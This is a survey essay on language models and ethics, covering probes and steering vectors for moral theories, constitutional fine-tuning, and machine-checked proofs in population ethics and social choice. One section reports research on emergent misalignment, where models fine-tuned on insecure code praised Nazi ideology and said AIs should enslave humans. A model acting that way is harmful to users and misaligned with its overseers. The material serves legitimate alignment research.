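A better test is to look for the categories without labels. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for them both with and without labels. With labels, probes for six moral foundations reached 100 percent accuracy at their best layers in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, though the test sets were small. The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. A cosine of 1 means two directions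 are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The foundations were therefore distinct but had something in common, which might be morality or just emotional charge.

When a program grouped a larger model's hidden states for moral sentences by similarity, without using labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. Their agreement peaked at 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

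Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty should be closer to each other than to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, but six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have given a p-value below 0.10. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups in the theory.

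### Kantian and utilitarian directions

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked three models whether acts were acceptable, citing a rule in some questions and mentioning outcomes in others. One direction in the models' activations separated the two framings, another separated permissible from prohibited acts, and the two directions were almost independent. Steering along the framing direction shifted the verdicts, but removing the directions had almost no selective effect. A probe correctly identified the framing of 19 out of 32 newly worded questions, compared with about 16 expected from guessing and 24 for a simple keyword search. Shi concludes that the models distinguish "two ways of being asked", which is much less than having two moral theories.

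In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested the theories more directly. They recorded three models' hidden states under an instruction to apply Kantian ethics and under a neutral one, and used the average difference as a Kantian steering vector. They built a utilitarian vector in the same way. Another model then scored answers to new dilemmas on how far they applied each theory.

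Asking for a theory in words raised its score and lowered its rival's. Adding either vector moved both scores in much the same way, and sometimes the two vectors produced identical answers, word for word. The reason is visible when the vectors are written as

v(Kant) = s + d and v(utilitarian) = s − d,

where s is what they share and d is what distinguishes them. The distinctive part accounted for only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of asking for some unnamed ethical framework.

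This doesn't support Parfit, because a common request to "apply a theory" is no evidence that the theories agree. The models can clearly reason in different ways, since written instructions separated the theories. Steering with d alone, at greater strength, also recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of those instructions. The same method separated an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the failure with ethical theories isn't simply a failure of steering, though Xu and Sun used only 32 test situations.

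Models may also mix ethical theories within a single answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through 1,200 scenarios in four steps. A scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55.4 to 57.7 percent of transitions between steps, and only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of answers kept the same leading theory throughout. Many of these changes may reflect small shifts in points, because the leading theory most often had only about 35.

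Probes trained on the two open models could partly predict these scores from hidden states. They worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they stuck to one theory. Steering at those layers widened this advantage in Qwen, from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, and eliminated it in Llama. However, Huang and colleagues compared steered models in a compressed format with unsteered models at full precision, so compression may explain part of the change.

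### Readable but unused

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, show that probes with high accuracy can mislead. In Llama-3.3-70B, their probes reached 95 percent accuracy on judgments about virtue and 84 percent on utilitarian ones. But when the researchers reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions often changed. Steering along the probes' directions altered the models' preference for answer A or B but didn't make their moral answers more accurate. The probes had apparently learned much about the format of the benchmark.

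In the 14-model study, a classifier using the output of the ten selected heads could identify which of the five standards a phrase involved 83 percent of the time. It did equally well with ten random heads, although these contributed far less to the verdicts. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much the heads it reads contribute to the verdicts.

Finding few neurons with moral labels doesn't show that a model does little moral processing. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used automatically written descriptions of the neurons that stood out on 54 moral prompts. Only about 5 percent of the descriptions concerned ethics, but the researchers point out that neurons without an ethical label could together still do much of the moral processing.

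### From text to thought, and from thought to truth

Even a structure that a model uses may reflect moral language rather than moral concepts. Stories about loyalty tend to mention teams and countries, and stories about sanctity tend to mention bodies and food, so a model could separate them by topic. A Kantian direction might likewise capture how Kantians write, which could be one of the personas the model learned in pretraining.

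Controls can rule out some of these explanations. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of near-identical pairs in which only the victim changes. In one example, a driver leaves either a child's seatbelt or their own unfastened. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral case 90 percent of the time, so it had learned more than topics. But the researchers also disabled neurons they had selected because they responded differently to moral pairs. The preference fell by about the same amount whether the driver endangered the child or only themselves, so those neurons seem to respond more to the kind of situation than to the moral standard.

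To draw conclusions about people from a model's internal workings, researchers must also assume that human minds organize moral judgment as models do. That assumption needs separate evidence, because models learn from text and people learn mostly from living with others. If researchers could use a model's internal structure to predict something new about people, such as which of their moral judgments change together, that would support the assumption.

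The result most favourable to Turiel's view would be one set of components that a model needs for moral verdicts but not for etiquette, and another that it needs for etiquette but not for moral verdicts. The shared heads are evidence against such a division in these models, but only weak evidence against one in people. They could still weaken an argument for Turiel's view, because if a model with shared machinery also treated moral rules as independent of authority, the same behaviour in people would be poor evidence that their machinery is separate. Shared machinery is no objection to the view that moral judgments are distinctive because of what they claim, for example that a duty binds us whatever we want. The same machinery can produce judgments with different content, just as a calculator can add prices and distances with the same circuits.

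Schein and Gray's view that harm underlies all moral judgment suggests that removing a model's direction for harm would weaken its verdicts on disloyalty and desecration as well as cruelty. If only the verdicts on cruelty changed, that would be evidence against their view as a description of the moral thinking in the training text.

Intervening on a model's internal workings could support a debunking argument against the model's own verdict. Suppose that removing a direction for physical contact made a model accept pushing the man off the footbridge, while removing a direction for using someone as a means made no difference. The model's objection would then seem to depend on personal force, as Greene thinks people's objection does. Such a result could not refute Kantianism or utilitarianism, because neither predicts anything about the layout of a neural network.

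## Does training a model on an ethical theory test the theory?

Fine-tuning a model on the answers that an ethical theory supports could show whether a model can learn the theory from examples, and how many it needs. It could also show whether the theory gives definite guidance in new cases. Researchers could train several models separately on the same examples and compare their verdicts on a case that none of them has seen. If the verdicts are split, either the theory or the examples may have left the case open. Finally, fine-tuning could show how well what a model learns from a limited set of cases carries over to new kinds of case. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this projectability in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that any finite set of observations fits many incompatible generalizations.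 For example, if a model refuses to help with harassment, its answers about harassment can't show whether it has learned not to harm people, not to violate their rights, or only not to discuss harassment.

A false theory could pass all of these tests. A model could learn astrology from a few thousand horoscopes, give a definite forecast for any date of birth, and apply the rules it learned for romance to careers. A true moral theory could also fail them. Many consequentialists say that their theory is a criterion of what makes acts right, not a procedure for deciding what to do. If consequences are hard to predict, a model that tries to apply the criterion directly could choose badly even though the criterion is correct.

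### Four constitutions

Del Pinal and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each. A constitution is a written set of principles used to produce or grade a model's post-training examples. One sets out consequentialism and another deontology. The third, based on virtue ethics, draws on Aristotle and calls for independent practical judgment. The fourth, which the researchers call subordinate, adapts Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, so that humans set the model's goals and the model carries them out.

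To make the training examples, the researchers asked the helpful model for something harmful, such as ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. It listed more than 35 methods. A much larger model, Hermes 3 405B, then criticized this answer using one constitution and rewrote it, repeating the process three times. The researchers trained the small model on the original request paired with the final answer. The final answer about the co-worker was a refusal under all four constitutions, but the reasons differed. The consequentialist reason was that sabotage does more harm than good, and the deontological reason was that it violates the co-worker's dignity.

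Each set of 1,000 examples contained 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many categories in the broad version, only harassment in one narrow version, and only illegal activity in the other. To test the models on subjects missing from their safety training, the researchers removed anything about chemical or biological dangers from the harassment requests and checked that the illegal-activity requests contained no misinformation. Each constitution had three versions, so there were twelve models.

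The first evaluation used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Each model answered every request five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the answers as harmful or safe. Before the constitutional training, 92.1 percent of the answers were harmful.

| Constitution | Harmful answers after broad training | After harassment only | After illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|
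| Virtue-ethical | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Even the narrow training made every model much safer, including on subjects left out of the training. The researchers call this emergent alignment. After training on harassment alone, the share of harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers fell from 97.6 percent to between 31.9 and 44.3 percent, depending on the constitution. After training on illegal activity alone, the share of harmful answers about misinformation fell from 90.7 percent to between 13.3 and 28.9 percent.

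The ranking of the constitutions changed as the test moved away from the training cases. After broad training, the virtue-ethical model was the safest, and the deontological and consequentialist models were statistically tied. After training on harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest. The three models did about equally well on misinformation after broad training. But after training on illegal activity, the consequentialist model gave harmful answers on misinformation 24.4 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the deontological model and 13.3 percent for the virtue-ethical model.

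These changes in rank are less certain than they look. In their significance tests, the researchers counted five answers to the same request as independent observations. They also trained only one model for each combination of constitution and examples, so a gap of three or four points could be an accident of one training run. The choice of examples also affected the harm rate more than the choice between the three main theories. Switching from harassment to illegal activity lowered the rate by 5 to 16 points, while the three theories were never more than 4.3 points apart overall.

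A test of refusals also does little to distinguish the theories, since refusing is right under all of them. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) had a small model check its own answers against an ethical standard during training, and varied the standard. Asimov's laws of robotics, the question of what Jesus would do and the conduct of a reasonable, law-abiding person all produced nearly the same results. But the test consisted of 24 harmless questions, on which these standards would rarely conflict.

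### Professing a theory

For their second evaluation, Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would say each of 360 statements of moral belief. Utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics had 100 statements each, and the other 60 were about deferring to authority. About half were worded so that a supporter of the view would disagree, which stops a model from scoring well by saying yes to everything.

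| Model | Agrees with utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before constitutional training | 61% | 63% | 93% | 57% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82% | 13% | 72% | 43% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84% | 32% | 76% | 38% |
| Deontological, broad | 16% | 63% | 80% | 53% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% | 89% | 53% |
| Virtue-ethical, broad | 59% | 69% | 90% | 45% |
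| Virtue-ethical, harassment only | 47% | 65% | 95% | 47% |
| Subordinate, broad | 25% | 30% | 42% | 33% |
| Subordinate, harassment only | 60% | 79% | 89% | 68% |

The researchers measured how distinctive each effect was by subtracting the average change in a model's agreement with the other three views from the change in its agreement with its own theory. Harassment training under the deontological constitution raised agreement with deontology by 33 points and changed agreement with the others by −26, −4 and −3.3, an average of −11.1, so the measure is 33 + 11.1 = 44.1. The average for the two narrow models was 37.5 points for deontology and 33.9 for consequentialism, but only 3.7 for the subordinate constitution and 3.4 for virtue ethics. With broad training, consequentialism scored 49.1 and deontology 20.4.

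The virtue ethics score had little room to rise because the model agreed with 93 percent of virtue ethics statements from the start. The broad subordinate model's score of 16.7 is misleading because the model hedged so often that its agreement with all four views fell, and its agreement with deference fell least.

Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that even narrow training can produce a distinctive ethical character and not just a generally good assistant. Their results for consequentialism and deontology support this. But the training answers included statements of the theory as well as verdicts. The deontological answer about the co-worker ends with the explanation that rightness depends on conforming to moral norms and not on good outcomes, which is close to several of the test statements. The models applied what they had learned from questions about office gossip to abstract questions,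 which is a real form of projection. The results don't show that a model can work out a theory from the theory's verdicts alone, or that it would act on the theory it states. To test this, researchers could remove the reasons from the training answers and then present the footbridge case.

The experiment also can't show whether consequentialism gives definite guidance. The consequentialist constitution allows versions of the theory that count total or average welfare, judge acts by their actual or expected consequences, and require the most good or only enough good. These versions often conflict, so a model trained on all of them at once has no single theory to apply.

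### Training on disputed cases

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained models on cases where ethical theories disagree. They started with 680 two-option dilemmas that had divided human annotators. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and picked an option for each theory. In one dilemma, a soldier has to decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude chose to kill as a utilitarian and to refuse as the other two. Its choices differed between theories on 171 dilemmas. An and Du used 119 of these to train three versions of Qwen3-4B, one for each theory, and tested them on 50 others.

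An and Du used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned 3 points if its choice matched the theory's label, lost 1 if it didn't, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2 points. Unlike De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who had rewarded good arguments for any conclusion, An and Du rewarded particular conclusions and vocabulary.

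The test prompt did not mention any ethical theory. Before training, the model's alignment scores were 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 for each of the other theories. Training on utilitarianism raised the utilitarian score to 0.964, and training on deontology raised the deontological score to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics produced no improvement.

The scores aren't percentages of correct choices. If s is the share of a theory's labels that the model's choices match, then

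score(theory) = e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(s/τ) over all three theories,

where τ is a constant. A small τ makes modest differences look large. If τ were 0.1, a model that matched 70 percent of the utilitarian labels and 30 percent of each of the others would get a utilitarian score of about 0.96. An and Du also report the best score that each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then declined.

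The paper attributes the failure with virtue ethics to the model already favouring it. That can't be the full explanation, because a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. Perhaps "act as a good person would" gives a small model less guidance than "produce the most good", or perhaps the training went wrong.

*MoralReason* is a better test than the four constitutions of whether a model can learn to choose as a theory recommends, because the theories recommend different choices in its test cases. It is a weaker test of projectability, because its training and test dilemmas came from the same collection. All the labels came from Claude's reading of each theory, so the utilitarian version learned to agree with Claude's idea of a utilitarian. A forced choice between two options also can't show whether the theory itself settles the case.

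### Insecure code and the unity of the virtues

Narrow training can also make a model worse in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave malicious answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, compared with none before the training. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of malicious answers was about 50 percent. GPT-4o praised Nazi ideology, for instance, and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

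Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to reveal, not on the code itself.

*Sorry Charlie StarKist Wants AI With Good Taste*, a column on the technology site DevOps.com, connects the result with the ancient idea that the virtues form a unity. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates suggests that every virtue is a kind of knowledge of what is good. Aristotle thought that nobody can fully possess one virtue without practical wisdom, and that anyone with practical wisdom has them all. The argument from the experiment might go like this:

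1. If the virtues were separate, training in one kind of wrongdoing would leave unrelated conduct as it was.
2. Training a model to slip flaws into people's code also makes it cruel and deceptive elsewhere.
3. The best explanation is that these vices have a common basis.
4. So there is some reason to think that the virtues have one too.

Emergent alignment provides similar evidence from the opposite direction. Models that learned to refuse requests for harassment also became much less likely to help with dangerous chemical and biological tasks.

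But the argument doesn't fit Aristotle's version or Socrates' well. Aristotle held that someone who lacks one virtue doesn't fully have the others, but someone who isn't fully generous need not be a would-be tyrant. Socrates held that bad conduct comes from ignorance of the good, but Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful, so they apparently still have the relevant knowledge.

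A model can also have one good trait without having others. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model trained on general helpfulness scored 73.3 percent for intellectual humility, compared with 40.0 percent for one trained on code, but the helpfulness training made other parts of its moral reasoning worse. An Aristotelian could reply that humility without wisdom isn't a real virtue, but then almost no experiment could test the thesis, including those that seem to support it.

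### A villain from the library

A rival explanation doesn't require the virtues to be connected. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, real and fictional. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably a villain, so training on sabotage makes the model more likely to play a villain, with a villain's other traits. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a "misaligned persona" feature inside the model controls the effect. The character also looks like a stock villain. The blogger thezvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, describes the behaviour as "what would sound the most evil right now" rather than strategic evil.

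The two explanations overlap, since writers may give villains several vices because vices go together in life. But they predict different results for familiar fictional characters who combine good and bad traits, such as the honourable thief who steals but never betrays a friend. Fine-tuning a model on that kind of theft should make it less loyal if the unity of the virtues is right, but should leave it loyal if the persona explanation is right.

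For a cleaner test, researchers could add stories to the pretraining text about an invented group of people who all cheat at cards and are unusually kind to animals. They would then fine-tune the model only on cheating and see whether it became kinder to animals. They could also separate the explanations by training on texts with different stock villains, such as texts from a single period.

Some existing evidence fits poorly with both. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how different 822 prompts were from the training data. The more different a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and training data. They argue that a general evil persona would not fade this way. When they simply instructed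 four models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

The four correlations behind that average varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69. In one model, Olmo, the trend was as strong under evil instructions as after fine-tuning. A persona could also be easier to trigger in situations that resemble its training.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a single basis for all vice. They took a version of Olmo that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice, and removed from its internal activity the direction associated with misalignment from insecure code. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Removing the direction associated with the medical advice instead reduced the share to 1.3 percent. If all the vices had a single basis, or came from a single villainous persona, the share should have fallen in both cases.

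Li and colleagues also worked with a model that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Liking bad music isn't a vice, so the spread of misalignment can't depend only on connections between virtues. *The other alignment problems* suggests that post-training links moral standards with standards of accuracy and taste, so that breaking one kind affects the others.

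Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, think that misaligned models lose some of their ability to keep characters apart. They had four models answer a moral questionnaire while playing different roles. After training on insecure code, a measure of how consistently the models played each role fell by 65 percent on average, which looks more like damage than a switch to a new character. The effect may also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but differences in the length of the answers turned out to explain most of the cure.

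### Theories with a head start

All of these experiments used models that had already read a lot about ethics. Fine-tuning on a well-known theory only has to pick out a pattern the model has already learned, but a model has to learn an unfamiliar theory almost entirely from the new examples. So a comparison between theories may mostly measure how often and how clearly people have written about them. Del Pinal and colleagues accept much of this, and expect even a good theory to project badly if the pretraining text doesn't represent it well. *Propaganda is all you need* (2024) raises a similar suspicion about emergent misalignment, that the direction researchers associate with evil may actually track how well something fits the dominant culture.

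Researchers can measure how much a model's prior knowledge of a theory contributes to the result. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) uses a minimal constitution that replaces ten articles on virtue with a bare instruction such as "Be virtuous", so the model has to rely on what it already associates with the word. The closer the resulting model is to one trained on the full constitution, the less the articles contributed. An invented theory would also be a useful control, such as one on which acts are right when they leave the fewest promises outstanding. If a model learned this theory from 500 examples and applied it to new subjects as well as it applies consequentialism, familiarity would not explain its success.

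Without such controls, a theory's success in training is weak evidence of anything except that the model was already familiar with the theory. Failure can be more informative. Suppose models trained separately on one precise version of consequentialism gave conflicting verdicts on a new case. A shortage of text would be an unlikely reason, since people have written about consequentialism for centuries. The training might be at fault, or the theory might have a gap, which a philosopher could check by working through the case. There may also be no single correct way to extend a moral outlook to new cases, a possibility that *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* raises with the example of medical experiments on pigs.

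Projectability also matters to anyone who relies on a model, whether or not the theory behind it is true. An organization that wants a utilitarian adviser needs to know that the model will still give utilitarian advice in situations its developers never considered. Some philosophers would go further and say that people should be able to teach a moral theory and live by it. For them, a theory would be worse if it were hard for people to learn, but a theory that is hard for a 7-billion-parameter model to learn may be easy for a child.

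## Can computers find contradictions in ethical theories and help resolve them?

An ethical theory's principles may contradict one another, or contradict a judgment that its supporters refuse to give up. These faults don't depend on how well a model can learn the theory. Philosophers have usually found such contradictions by hand, but computers can now check the arguments, and they sometimes find something people have missed.

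### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. A user states definitions, premises and a conclusion in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Two popular proof assistants are Lean and Isabelle/HOL, where HOL stands for higher-order logic.

Isabelle also has tools that do some of the searching. Sledgehammer passes a problem to several automatic provers, which look for a proof. Nitpick looks for an example, usually a very small one, in which every statement on a list is true. If Sledgehammer derives a contradiction from a list of moral principles, they can't all be true. If Nitpick finds an example that satisfies them, they are consistent. If both searches fail, we still don't know whether the principles are consistent.

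Neither result relies on a machine's moral judgment. The kernel treats "better than" as a relation between two things, and it would check the proof the same way if the relation were "taller than". People still have to decide whether the premises are plausible and whether the formal statements mean the same as the originals.

The best-known success is in metaphysics. The logician Kurt Gödel left a set of axioms from which he derived the existence of God. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2024) recalls that nobody noticed the axioms were inconsistent until an automatic prover called Leo-II found the contradiction in 2013.

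### The mere addition paradox

Parent and Benzmüller applied these tools to Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, a puzzle from population ethics, the field that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose that we can measure welfare in numbers and that any life above zero is worth living.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
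| A+ | The same 100 people at 10, plus 100 others at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

Three judgments about these populations seem plausible:

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total and average, and no inequality.
3. A is better than B, because everyone in A is better off than anyone in B.

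Transitivity is the principle that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. B is at least as good as A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, so by transitivity B is at least as good as A. But if A is better than B, then B is not at least as good as A.

Giving up the third judgment leads to conclusions much harder to accept than 200 people at 8, because the same reasoning applies again to B. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth, so after 20 rounds there are about 105 million people at a welfare of roughly 0.12. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion: for any large population with excellent lives, a much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living would be better.

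Total utilitarians, who rank populations by the sum of welfare, accept this and reject the third judgment. Average utilitarians reject the first, because adding the extra people lowers the average from 10 to 7. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others have suggested rejecting transitivity instead. Many philosophers find that too radical because it threatens the idea that we can rank outcomes at all.

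### How much of transitivity has to go

Parent and Benzmüller used Isabelle to test whether a smaller change would be enough. They used a logic of obligation that ranks possible worlds by how good they are. In this logic, Y is obligatory given X if all the best X-worlds are Y-worlds. "A is at least as good as B" becomes "A is permitted, given A or B", which means that at least one of the best worlds containing either population contains A. "A is better than B" adds that B is forbidden.

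Calling a world "best" commonly means either that it is at least as good as every alternative or that no alternative is better. These definitions differ only when some worlds can't be compared.

Sledgehammer derived a contradiction from the three judgments when transitivity was assumed, and Nitpick found a ranking that satisfied all three when it wasn't. The researchers then tried three weaker conditions. Acyclicity only forbids loops in which each world is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Quasi-transitivity requires "better than" to be transitive but doesn't require this of "equally good". An interval order requires every pair of worlds to be comparable, but it also lets "equally good" fail to be transitive, as when nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar but everyone can taste a thousand.

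| Condition on the ranking | Best worlds are at least as good as every alternative | Best worlds have no better alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Contradiction | Contradiction if the number of worlds is finite |
| Interval order | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Quasi-transitivity | Consistent | Contradiction if the number of worlds is finite |
| Acyclicity | Consistent | Consistent |

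Acyclicity is easiest to understand if each population has just one world. Let A be better than B, B better than A+, and A+ exactly as good as A. All three judgments are true, and there is no loop of better worlds. Someone choosing among the three populations can sensibly choose A, because neither of the others is better. The drawback is that A is no better than A+, even though A is better than B and B is better than A+. The solution also works only if the first judgment is that adding 100 people with decent lives makes the world no worse. If the judgment is instead that adding them makes the world better, then A+ is better than A, which completes a loop and brings back the contradiction.

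Quasi-transitivity is less helpful than it looks in the table. It fails if there is only one world for each population. A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A would have to be better than A+, which contradicts the premise that A+ is not worse than A. The rankings that satisfy quasi-transitivity need extra structure, such as several worlds with the same population, some of which can't be compared with each other. This is a legitimate possibility, since worlds differ in more than who lives in them and how well they live. But Parfit's puzzle compares populations with everything else equal, so this solution partly answers a different question.

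Under the second definition of "best", the contradiction can also be avoided by keeping transitivity and accepting an endless series of better and better worlds containing B. Sledgehammer confirmed the contradiction for up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller had to prove by hand that it holds for every finite number. They consider the infinite solution questionable because, if there is always a better world, there are no best worlds. It is then trivially true that all the best worlds are Y-worlds, whatever Y is, so everything becomes obligatory.

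Parent and Benzmüller say that philosophers had mostly overlooked the option of weakening transitivity without abandoning it, but they leave the question of whether goodness could really have such a structure to ethicists.

### An argument for rights

Proof assistants can also check arguments that are supposed to establish a moral principle. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any agent who denies that all agents have certain rights contradicts themselves. In outline:

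1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them.
5. I claim this right simply because I am an agent, so I must grant it to every other agent.

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL. They needed a logic that could handle both obligations and the word "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. Isabelle verified a version of the argument, but only after they stated linking principles that Gewirth leaves implicit. Critics have long attacked the step from needing something to having a right to it. The formal version doesn't answer their objection, but they can use it to identify which principles to reject.

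Formalizing an argument takes several attempts. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes a cycle in which a philosopher proposes a formal reading, uses a proof assistant to test whether the argument is valid, consistent and free of circularity, and revises the reading. The method resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the philosopher adjusts the meanings of terms as well as principles. Sometimes the process shows that a claim doesn't follow. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) presents counterexamples, checked in Lean, to the idea that two propositions in Spinoza's *Ethics* reduce to the principle that everything has an explanation.

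### Three proofs by Claude

In these projects, people chose the premises. In 2026, a writer who had published a proof in population ethics tried letting a language model choose them. The writer asked Anthropic's Claude for new impossibility theorems in three sessions, with different guidance in each. An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing can satisfy every condition on a list, although each is attractive on its own.

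Claude's first proof built on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorem that no ranking of populations satisfies all of a small set of plausible conditions. Claude argued that being uncertain about which moral theory is correct doesn't avoid this problem. The writer found this somewhat interesting but obvious. In the second proof, Claude concluded that a view on which total welfare and relief for whoever has the most serious complaint both matter either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale. The writer thought this uninteresting because it followed entirely from how a complaint was defined. In the third, Claude concluded that no AI agent can meet five conditions for being aligned with human interests. This was a special case of the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem that no rule for collective decisions can always respect unanimous preferences while giving individuals the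 final say over some private matters.

A commenter objected more harshly that the first proof added almost nothing, because Arrhenius's theorem already covers every complete and transitive ranking, including one that takes moral uncertainty into account. Claude had also introduced an axiom that the proof never used, defended it, and then admitted that the result held without it. One condition in the second proof was restricted to populations that differ by no more than some fixed amount, which is true of any two populations.

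AI's record in mathematics in the same year is very different. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and published a Lean version of the proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists both. Lehalle (2026) recounts in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that an AI system also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

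The commenter suggested two reasons for the gap. Developers can train models on mathematics by automatically checking their answers, which is hard to do in philosophy. Pretraining text also contains a lot of bad philosophical reasoning and relatively little bad mathematics. Both reasons are plausible, but three short sessions are weak evidence that the gap exists. The writer didn't say which version of Claude it was, and the commenter suspected that its extended reasoning was off. The mathematical successes were also results that mathematicians already wanted, while Claude had to find something worth proving. A fairer test would have a strong model produce hundreds of theorems with Lean proofs, discard those that follow easily from known results, and have philosophers rate the rest without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

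### Newer results about voting

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, is a more promising area for automated work because its axioms are already precise. Its most famous result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, is that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of conditions that includes having no dictator. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* contains an Isabelle-checked proof of the theorem.

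Computers have since produced new theorems in the field. Eberl and Lederer (2026) studied rules that combine voters' rankings into a collective ranking. They proved that with four or more options, no rule can treat all voters alike, respect unanimity and be strategyproof. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result closer to their true ranking by submitting a false one. They found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a list of yes-or-no constraints can all hold at once, and verified it in Isabelle.

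The same methods can also show that something is possible. In some elections, whichever candidate wins, most voters would have preferred another. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) shows that electing a committee of three can avoid this problem when there are fewer than nine candidates. In that case, there is always a committee such that no outsider is preferred to all three members by half or more of the voters. This holds for any number of voters because the paper's program uses the share of voters with each ranking of the candidates. Earlier programs had to fix the number of voters and could handle only about a dozen.

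Zilberstein and colleagues report that generative AI is increasingly successful on open problems in social choice, though its proofs can be hard to verify. *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field, in which a language model tried three times to improve a bound. It made no progress in two attempts, and in the third it claimed an improvement, but its proof appears to be wrong. A proof assistant would protect readers from that kind of mistake.

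### What stays hard when proof is cheap

Contradictions are easy to produce. For example, "lying is always wrong" contradicts "lying to a murderer is permissible", but that conflict is too obvious to publish as a theorem. An impossibility theorem is interesting when people would accept each premise separately but wouldn't expect the premises to conflict. A program can test whether premises conflict much more easily than it can tell whether the conflict would surprise philosophers.

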